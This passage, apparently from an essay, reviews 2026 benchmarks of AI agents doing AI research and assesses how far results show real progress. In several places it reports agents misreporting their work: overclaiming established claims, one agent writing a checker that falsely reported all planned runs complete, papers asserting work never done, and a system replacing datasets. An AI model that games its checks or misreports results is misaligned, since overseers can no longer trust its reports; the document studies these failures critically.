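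*InnovatorBench* is an earlier test, from October 2025. Its 20 tasks come from 14 papers and include designing training data, reward functions and scaffolds, according to *Interaction as Intelligence Part II* (2025). Agents showed promise on tasks that mostly involved code, but were weak at designing rewards, managing resources and planning long projects. The last two weaknesses also appear in the ResearchGym logs, so they are not limited to ResearchGym's five tasks.

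### Training a small model in ten hours

The clearest evidence of progress comes from a task with less room for invention. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on post-training, the stage that turns a base model that can only continue text into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, one test to prepare it for, and ten hours on one graphics processor. It has internet access but no starter code, data or training settings. The researchers ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations of four base models and seven tests.

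The overall score is a weighted average over the tests. The weight of test i is proportional to

wᵢ = 1 ÷ (official score − base score)

where the official score belongs to the assistants that the models' own developers trained. Tests on which the developers gained little therefore count for more.

The table compares the best agent in the March 2026 paper with a later model, whose scores come from *TrainExplorer* (2026). The first two columns show the base models without further training, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with a few.

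| Test | Base model | Base model with examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
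| Coding | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

In March, Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average, which sounds impressive until we look at the second column. Base models often fail because they don't give their answers in the right format, and a few examples fix much of this without any training. Opus 4.6 beat that simple remedy by only 5.1 points, and all of its lead came from function calling, in which a model has to write a command for another program in exactly the right form. This test has only about 7.5% of the weight, but the gain on it was enormous:

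0.0746 × (75.9 − 1.7) ≈ 5.5

On the other six tests together, ten hours of training did slightly worse than showing the model a few examples.

GPT-5.6 Sol beat the examples on all seven tests, by 18.1 points overall. Its gains are large in writing, school maths and coding, and small in competition maths. This is a real change within a few months, not just a better best run. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Sol is 13 points, while the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same agent in the March results was 0.8 to 4.5 points.

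Successive models from one company show the trend more clearly:

| Claude model, in Claude Code | Score | OpenAI model, in Codex | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | GPT-5.2 | 21.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 28.6 | GPT-5.5 | 27.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |

Each Claude model scored higher than the one before, while OpenAI's scores did not improve between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and then rose quickly. The scores for the last two models in each column come from *TrainExplorer*. Where its table overlaps with the March paper, the overall scores differ by about a point or less, so combining the two sets of scores seems reasonable. The scaffolds may also have improved, so the gains may not come entirely from the models.

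Agents have even beaten the official versions in a few cases. In March, one agent raised the Gemma-3-4B model's score on function calling to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version. Rank and colleagues point out that Google trained a general assistant, whereas the agent optimized for a single test. They also picked their three examples from many hundreds of runs, and in one example the agent led by only two points, 33% to 31%.

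### Adjusting a recipe or changing it

A higher score could mean that agents have become better at choosing what to try, or just better at carrying out a familiar method. Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Opus 4.5 prepared a model for the coding test. The agent first trained a small add-on to the model using about 203,000 worked examples, but the job timed out after nearly six hours. It then scored 28.7% after training on 20,000 examples, and 37.3% after two passes over 30,000 examples. The agent recovered sensibly from a bad estimate but never reconsidered the method itself.

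*TrainExplorer* measured how often agents switch to a different training strategy, and found a rate of 9.5% for Claude Code running GLM-5.2. The agents usually kept their first strategy and adjusted its details, often changing several at once, so they couldn't tell which change had helped. Agents in ResearchGym also settled early on one approach, and this seems to have persisted in newer models even as their scores rose.

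A better scaffold can partly compensate. *TrainExplorer*'s own system gives the agent a library of more than 300 papers to choose strategies from and lets it change only one component per experiment. With the same model, the switch rate rose to 37.5% and the overall score rose from 31.7 to 39.0. In a smaller comparison on one base model, the complete system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the library and 34.2 without the single-change rule. Careful researchers ordinarily consult the literature and change one thing at a time, but here people had to build both habits into the software.

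Models can also learn better habits from examples. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, built a dataset of 350 complete records of agents training models, using only runs in which the agent followed the rules and closed more than half the gap between the base model and its official version. A language model then rated each decision in the records. When the researchers trained GLM-5.3 on the full records, its score on six PostTrainBench tasks rose from 36.6 to 45.6. When they left out messages with poor decisions, the score was 48.2.

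Most of the gain therefore came from practice with this kind of work, and a smaller part from imitating only the good decisions. This suggests that training can correct some failures of judgment, which supports the optimistic view of ResearchGym's failed runs. But Zheng and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same kind of project, in which the goal was to improve a language model's benchmark score. To show that their model had learned to do research more generally, they would have to test it on other kinds of projects, such as the ResearchGym tasks.

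### Carrying out someone else's idea

PostTrainBench gives an agent one number to raise, whereas most research projects have to support several claims that depend on one another. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on one such project, from the literature review to the finished paper. The project came from a published method for decoding movement from brain recordings. The agents received the method's core idea and had to establish ten claims, four about what the method had to do and six about what the experiments had to show. Each system did the project twice, and two language models judged every run.

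The nine systems had 90 claims to establish between them in each round. Claude Opus 5 judged that they had established 14 in the first round and 16 in the second. GPT-6 Astra was stricter and accepted 5 and 9. Of the 14 claims that Opus 5 accepted in the first round, 13 concerned the method itself. The other, about how fast the decoder ran, was the only one of 54 experimental claims that it accepted. The agents usually failed to establish even what the method had to do, and none showed that the method beat every baseline on all three subjects, which was the main claim.

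Newer models still did better. The scores are out of 100 and average both runs and both judges, while the other columns give Opus 5's verdicts on the first run:

| Model, in Codex | Overall score | Claims established | Claims the agent reported as established |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4 | 3 of 10 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6 | 4 of 10 | 8 |

The rise in the overall score is less impressive for three reasons. Sol and Astra ran in a later batch and had context windows of 872,000 tokens, compared with 272,000 for GPT-5.5, which may explain part of the improvement. The scoring also rewards well-executed experiments even when they fail to support their claims, giving them three out of four points for completion. Finally, the newer models claimed about twice as many successes as they had, while GPT-5.5 claimed none although it had one, so the improvement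 looks much larger in the agents' own reports than it was.

The agents also stopped very early. They had 72 hours, but in the first round GPT-5.5 finished in 18 minutes and Astra in 66, and five of the nine systems took no longer than Astra. Astra reported eight successes and had almost three days left to check them. This failure differs from those in ResearchGym, where many of the runs ended because they ran out of budget.

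### What a detailed plan changes

Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents are better at planning research than at carrying it out, because all nine systems scored higher for design than for execution. But a second experiment complicates this conclusion. They gave three of the systems the published project's own outputs from the earlier stages, including its claims, method and experiment plan, and had them carry out each stage separately. In the first round, Opus 5's counts of established claims changed as follows:

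| System | Using its own plans | Using the paper's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Kimi Code with K3 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Many of the failures that looked like poor execution therefore began with poor plans. For example, Sol compared its decoder with baselines it chose itself instead of the ones the claim required. It also tested the decoder with 70% of the recorded brain cells available, when the claim required a test at 20%. Sol ran these experiments, but they couldn't establish the claims.

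This experiment is a more informative version of ResearchGym's hint experiment, in which agents received a short description of the experts' idea and still never beat a baseline. Together, they suggest that an idea alone doesn't help much, but an idea with a detailed plan does. The comparison is imperfect because the agents with the paper's plans also started each stage in a fresh workspace with its own time limit. A detailed plan also contains many of the decisions a researcher would normally make, so success with one shows that the agents can be good assistants, but not that they could lead the project.

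Extra software for organising research helped on PostTrainBench but not here. GPT-5.5 scored 45.0 in plain Codex, 43.0 and 39.2 with two added sets of research skills, and 37.3 and 21.4 in two systems built for automated research. One likely reason is that every PostTrainBench experiment ends with the score that the agent has to raise, so a system that organises experiments well gets reliable feedback. In the brain-recording project, an agent had to decide for itself whether its evidence supported a claim, and more attempts don't help much if it gets that wrong.

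The evidence comes from only two projects. On the second, the systems established 25 of 88 claims, or 28%, so the rate depends on the paper. The judges may also undervalue a good alternative, since the claims follow one published solution.

### Building whole AI systems

The most striking success of 2026 is in engineering. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sets six tasks that cover most of what it takes to build an AI agent. Three are stages of training a model. The others are running a large model efficiently for users, writing the software around a coding agent, and sharing a cluster of processors among 28 models. The agents had four to twelve hours per task, minimal starting code and no internet access. They competed with software and training recipes that human engineers had built, on the same hardware.

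One of the 11 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks. It scored 1.25 on the benchmark's overall index, while the other ten averaged 0.60. Because a single agent did this, we can't dismiss the result as a selection of the best scores from different agents. Zhou and colleagues also attacked their own grading software to find loopholes, and blocked every attack they tried.

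They suggest that Opus 5.5 "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity", meaning the point at which agents can take full charge of developing AI. That claim is much stronger than the comparison supports. The human systems were mostly general tools or published recipes, and some had been adapted to the test. The post-training recipe, for instance, was written for eight processors of another type, and the researchers moved it to four and switched off one of its features. The agent, by contrast, could tailor everything to one workload and one measure. A fairer comparison would be with a team of engineers given the same twelve hours and the same measure.

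The agents couldn't download the existing systems, but the models probably learned in training how such systems work. Rebuilding a known kind of system well enough to outperform the original takes great skill, and laboratories would pay for it. But finding a method that nobody has described takes a different skill.

*RSIGym* (2026) had six agents try to improve another AI system on five tests. They succeeded in 29 of the 30 pairings of agent and test, so agents now routinely make some improvement. The size of the improvement varied widely: Opus 5 achieved 97% of the possible gain on competition maths but only 18% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command line. Doubling the budget gave mixed results. The newer Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 (0.45 compared with 0.48), although it clearly scored highest on *Singularity-Bench*. A model's rank on one of these tests therefore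 doesn't reliably predict its rank on another.

### Whether success is becoming more frequent

These tests define success in such different ways that we can't put their results on one scale:

| What the agent does | Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a method | ResearchGym | Beating the strongest earlier method | 1 of 15 runs |
| Finds a method | *RSI-Forge* | Beating a reproduced baseline | 68 of 120 environments, best of 12 sessions |
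| Finds a method | MLS-Bench-Lite | Beating every supplied human method | 43.3% of tasks, using the *JANUS* search |
| Carries out a given idea | ResearchFlow-Eval | Meeting a published paper's criteria | 5 to 16 of 90 claims |
| Tunes known techniques | PostTrainBench | Approaching the official versions' 51.1 | 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Improves an existing system | *RSIGym* | Beating the system's starting score | 29 of 30 combinations |
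| Builds a known kind of system | Singularity-Bench | Matching human-built software | 6 of 6 tasks, for the best of 11 agents |

Only comparisons on the same test can show whether models have improved, and most of these show that they have. Average scores rose on PostTrainBench and ResearchFlow-Eval, so newer models' typical results have improved as well as their best ones. Progress is uneven, though. *AutoLab* compared four pairs of older and newer models using the same scaffold and 36 tasks. Three of the newer models made modest gains, but Qwen 3.6 Plus did worse than its predecessor, both on average and in its best of three runs.

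None of this directly measures whether agents beat published methods more often. We could try to infer it from the rise in average scores. Suppose that an agent's scores follow a normal distribution and that it succeeds when it passes a fixed threshold, T. Its success rate is then

P(success) = 1 − Φ((T − μ) ÷ σ)

where μ is its average score, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A success rate of 6.7% means that the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, the rate goes up to 16%, and if it rises by a whole one, to 31%. Under these assumptions, even moderate progress would soon turn a rare success into a fairly common one.

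The assumptions fail if scores cluster just below the threshold. An agent that fixes its bugs and tunes familiar techniques well may reliably reach the baseline and then stop improving, as Codex seemed to on two ResearchGym tasks. Its average score would rise a lot while its success rate stayed near zero. We can't tell from the rise on PostTrainBench whether this will happen, because agents there can make large gains with well-known techniques.

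Agents get their strongest results when people give them a score to raise and they can measure it repeatedly. Older benchmarks such as RE-Bench and MLE-bench also worked this way, and Jiang and colleagues describe them as measuring how far experiments improve a score. Results are much weaker when the agent has to decide which experiment would settle a claim. Even in those tasks, people had already chosen the question and written down what would count as an answer.

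## Testing research that no script can score

Researchers seldom begin a project with the question chosen and the test of success written down. To find out whether agents can work without either, evaluators have to replace the scoring script with human judges or with a model that applies criteria set by people.

### What a grader decides in advance

An agent given a repository with a grader doesn't have to make several of the hardest decisions. On time-series explanation, the experts had already supplied the question and the measure. The agent also never had to decide whether its evidence was strong enough to support a conclusion, because only the score counted.

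A grader also makes it easier to recognise a failing approach. An agent that scores far below the baseline has good reason to try something else, even if ResearchGym's agents often didn't. Without a grader, a bad result could mean that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small to tell. Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and tests it on a small dataset. The test would detect a real effect only 20% of the time and would report a false one 5% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right is still

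(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

so the researcher has learned almost nothing and should run a bigger test. If that test would detect a real effect 90% of the time and also finds nothing, dropping the idea makes sense.

### Two questions with unpublished answers

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents handle such decisions, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers or have learned them in training. Those researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

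The first project, Personas, was to find out whether traits in a language model's behaviour correspond to directions in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which would let developers measure, combine and control those traits. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect harmful changes in the data without access to the right answers.

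Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 for model calls, additional credit for graphics processors, full internet access, and five days, which the researchers extended to six. Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools.

The authors rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
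|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The Personas agent had trouble designing a measure. It trained models on text that showed a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mostly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, said this may be circular because a model trained on formal text will use formal words whether or not anything deeper has changed. The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

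Both reviewers still praised the literature reviews and the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments on graphics processors without trouble. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the authors' own first ideas. Nguyen confirmed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, and commended the paper's honest account of its limitations. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents solved every technical problem except one bug in OpenClaw.

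### Giving up too early and finishing too soon

The logs show that both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these decisions to small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, weak evidence that should have led to a bigger experiment. Each agent also tested its most original idea first, so it discarded its best ideas early and was left with its weakest.

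The agents could have afforded bigger experiments. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model-call budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their spending and had instructions to use what remained.

The agents also had good advice. Over about 15 rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. In its final self-review, the TabPFN agent warned that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's objection. But the agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When the outside tools gave conflicting assessments, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

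The agents were fairly good at testing whether a claim was true but poor at judging whether it was worth making, so their problem was not simple carelessness. The Personas agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and reported the result even though it overturned the paper's main claim. The TabPFN agent caught a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its findings. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results in its paper.

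Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether the model or the scaffold was responsible. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Nearly 100 hours went unused. It found a dataset that had changed in the real world, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were still too small, and the researchers judged that it had contributed nothing new. They report no scores from the original authors for this run.

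### How much two rejections can show

Two failures in two attempts are compatible with any success rate from zero to 84%, by the exact method used earlier. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and may not represent other kinds of AI research. They also acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The reviewers are also coauthors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

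Bias probably didn't decide the outcome, because the main criticisms are specific enough for others to check. Both papers also broke the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection. The AI reviewer's verdicts also support this, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the reviewer never saw a good paper and may reject everything.

We can't tell from the study how people would have done under the same conditions. The original authors spent months on their projects and used far more computing time. A blind reviewer might also have rejected their papers, since NeurIPS rejects most submissions. In a better version of the study, outside specialists would review the human and AI papers together without knowing which were which.

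The agents also had to submit a paper, with no option to report that they had failed. A human researcher with only weak negative results might have kept working or published nothing.

### Fifteen problems from working scientists

*Into the Unknown*, a much larger study led from Carnegie Mellon University, uses questions that nobody is known to have answered. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Most of the scientists work or have worked at US national laboratories, and their 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half of the problems have no single number to improve. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and has to work out which experiments would answer that.

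The scientists also set the conditions that a successful follow-up had to meet. Claude Opus 5 drafted detailed checklists from these conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the checklists and instructions. The agents could read all the conditions before they started. Nine agents attempted every problem, with internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the software restarted it and prompted it to review its work, for up to five rounds.

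Each of the 135 papers faced three tests:

- Integrity: do the paper's claims match its code and logs?
- Completeness: did the agent supply everything the task required?
- Sufficiency: does the work meet the scientist's conditions for success?

No paper passed all three tests. The study's AI judge found that 114 papers failed on integrity, only one was complete, and none was sufficient. The table gives the results for the six agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The other three agents, which used open-weight models, did worse on the research items, and none of their papers passed on integrity.

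| Model | Integrity items passed | Research items passed | Papers that passed every integrity item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |

Newer models generally did better here too, although the count of fully successful papers hides it. A paper has to pass every item, so the chance of complete success stays low until the chance of passing each item is very high. If a checklist had 20 independent items and an agent passed each with 84% probability, it would pass all 20 only 3% of the time:

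0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03

An agent that passes each item 95% of the time would pass all of them 36% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a score can be zero shortly before it rises rapidly.

The standard may also be higher than the one human researchers meet. An item passes only if it gets the highest rating. In one problem, the best outcome is to match two existing methods with at most half the measurements on at least four of five test functions. A scientist might consider a smaller gain worth publishing. Because nobody has carried out these follow-ups, we don't know whether a good human paper would pass every item, or whether every target is achievable.

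The failures in the logs are harder to excuse, because the agents didn't follow their own plans. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 logs and found that in 58 the agent was too easily satisfied by its own checks. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a program that checked its progress against the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete. In 34 of the 64 logs, the agent noticed an unmet requirement but only documented it or settled for a weaker solution, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

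### Whether the AI judge was right

GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the gradings agreed. To check these verdicts, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review three anonymous AI papers on their own problem. The researchers split the reviews into separate criticisms, and counted how many the checklist covered and how often the judge agreed with those:

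| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the checklist | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

These percentages are averages over papers. Agreement on the last question falls to 64% when all criticisms are pooled. In one case, the judge approved a paper's discussion of earlier work because it made many comparisons. The scientist objected that the paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method.

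The perfect agreement in the first row supports the finding that the papers missed their goals. But the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so it tests whether the judge detects real faults, not how often it reports faults that don't exist. A judge that failed every paper would also agree with every criticism. The scientists saw only papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody has checked the judge this way on papers by the two models with the highest scores.

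The 114 integrity failures need even more caution, because the scientists' three questions didn't cover integrity. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper about wrongly attributed numbers in agents' reports, argues that evidence of this kind comes almost entirely from expert review or a single AI judge. It reports no known study that compares integrity verdicts with blinded human labels claim by claim. When Lee and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-6 Astra, on 52 papers, all four gradings gave the same integrity verdict 86.5% of the time. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the figure was only 69.2%. GPT-6 Astra was also the best-scoring contestant, and as the judge it may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

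Random errors by the judge can't explain most of the failures, though. Even if a paper could fail up to 10% of its integrity items and pass, 104 of the 135 would fail, including every paper from the six weaker agents.

"Integrity" also covers more than dishonesty. The judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code or protocol in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the records in 85, and claims of work that the agent had not done in 68. It found results typed directly into the code in only two. This may explain why Opus 4.8 failed on integrity in all 15 of its papers but seemed honest to Kirgis and colleagues, who were looking for deliberate misrepresentation. Their scaffold also told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and that agent caught five made-up or misreported results before they reached the papers. Readers can't rely on a false claim even if it was an honest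 mistake, but checks for such mistakes are much easier to build into software than better judgment is.

### A paper that reviewers liked

AI agents have also had an occasional success in open-ended research. The Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners built The AI Scientist-v2, the system that Luo and colleagues later caught replacing datasets. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions.

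The system had to do more itself than the ResearchGym agent did. People gave it only a broad topic, and it chose the hypothesis, the experiments and the measure. It tested a change to training meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways. The change did not help and sometimes did harm. The reviewers appreciated the paper's clear account of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the idea should have worked.

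People also chose which papers to submit. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team read the generated papers and submitted the three it thought best, while also considering variety. The company does not say how many papers it chose from, so we can't calculate the system's success rate. The rate of one in three applies only to papers that experts had already selected.

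Acceptance at a workshop also sets a low bar. Workshops like this one accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences, and this one encouraged papers about negative results. Suppose that the papers were weak and each had only a 20% chance of acceptance. At least one of the three would still get in about half the time:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Reviewers' decisions are also partly luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The AI Scientist-v2's paper never got a final decision from the organisers, who could still have rejected it, because the team had agreed in advance to withdraw it.

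The most useful judgment comes from the developers, who had reason to be generous. They reviewed the three papers by the main conference's standards and concluded that none was good enough. They found possible overlap between datasets, inaccurate captions, and a citation that credited a well-known type of network to the wrong author. In a workshop abstract also called *The AI Scientist-v2*, they acknowledge that the system struggles to produce genuinely novel, high-impact ideas.

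The accepted paper therefore shows that in 2025 a system could occasionally produce a complete paper good enough for a workshop. The ResearchGym result is stronger evidence of how often this happens, because Garikaparthi and colleagues reported all 15 runs.

### Whether these failures cancel the ResearchGym success

Failure on one kind of task doesn't disprove success on another. If the winning ResearchGym score is real, the agent beat a published method on that measure, no matter how badly other agents do at plasma physics.

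The counts of successes don't even show that open-ended research is harder for agents. GPT-6 Astra had no fully successful paper in 15 attempts, while ResearchGym's agent had one success in 15 runs. An agent with a true success rate of one in 15 would have no successes in 15 attempts about 36% of the time:

(14/15)¹⁵ ≈ 0.36

The two tests also set very different standards. The winning ResearchGym run would probably fail a checklist like the scientists', because it completed only one of seven sub-tasks, did worse than the baseline on one of its two metrics, and included no ablation. The judge in *Into the Unknown* flagged 83 papers for missing the scientists' targets but did not flag the other 52 for this. A script that checked only the targets might therefore have credited agents with dozens of successes, some based on numbers that conflict with the logs.

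So some of the contrast between success on scored tasks and failure on open-ended ones comes from how much each test examines. This weakens both the ResearchGym result as evidence that agents can do research and the open-ended failures as evidence that they can't.

The failures limit what the success means, because they suggest that the agent relied on the grader for judgment it lacked. In open-ended projects, agents accepted weak evidence, trusted their own checks too easily and gave up on good ideas too soon. A grader partly protects an agent from all three mistakes, because the score after each attempt shows how far the agent still has to go.

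Researchers could test this explanation by having agents attempt the ResearchGym tasks without seeing an official score until they submit their final method. The agents would have to set aside some data, design their own test and decide when to stop. If they succeeded about as often as they do when they can see their scores, the grader's feedback would not explain their success. If their success rate fell sharply, we should describe the ability as searching for a higher score. The experiment would need an agent that already beats the baselines fairly often, because a fall from one success in 15 would be almost impossible to detect.

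How much this limit matters for automating AI research depends on how much of the work a script can score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole. If agents do a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

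If half of the work can be scored and agents do that part a hundred times as fast, research goes only about twice as fast, or about nine times as fast if 90% can be scored. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress where results are easy to verify, such as in making AI systems more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress overall. Nobody has measured how much of research can be scored, and the share could grow if researchers find ways to score work on more of their questions.
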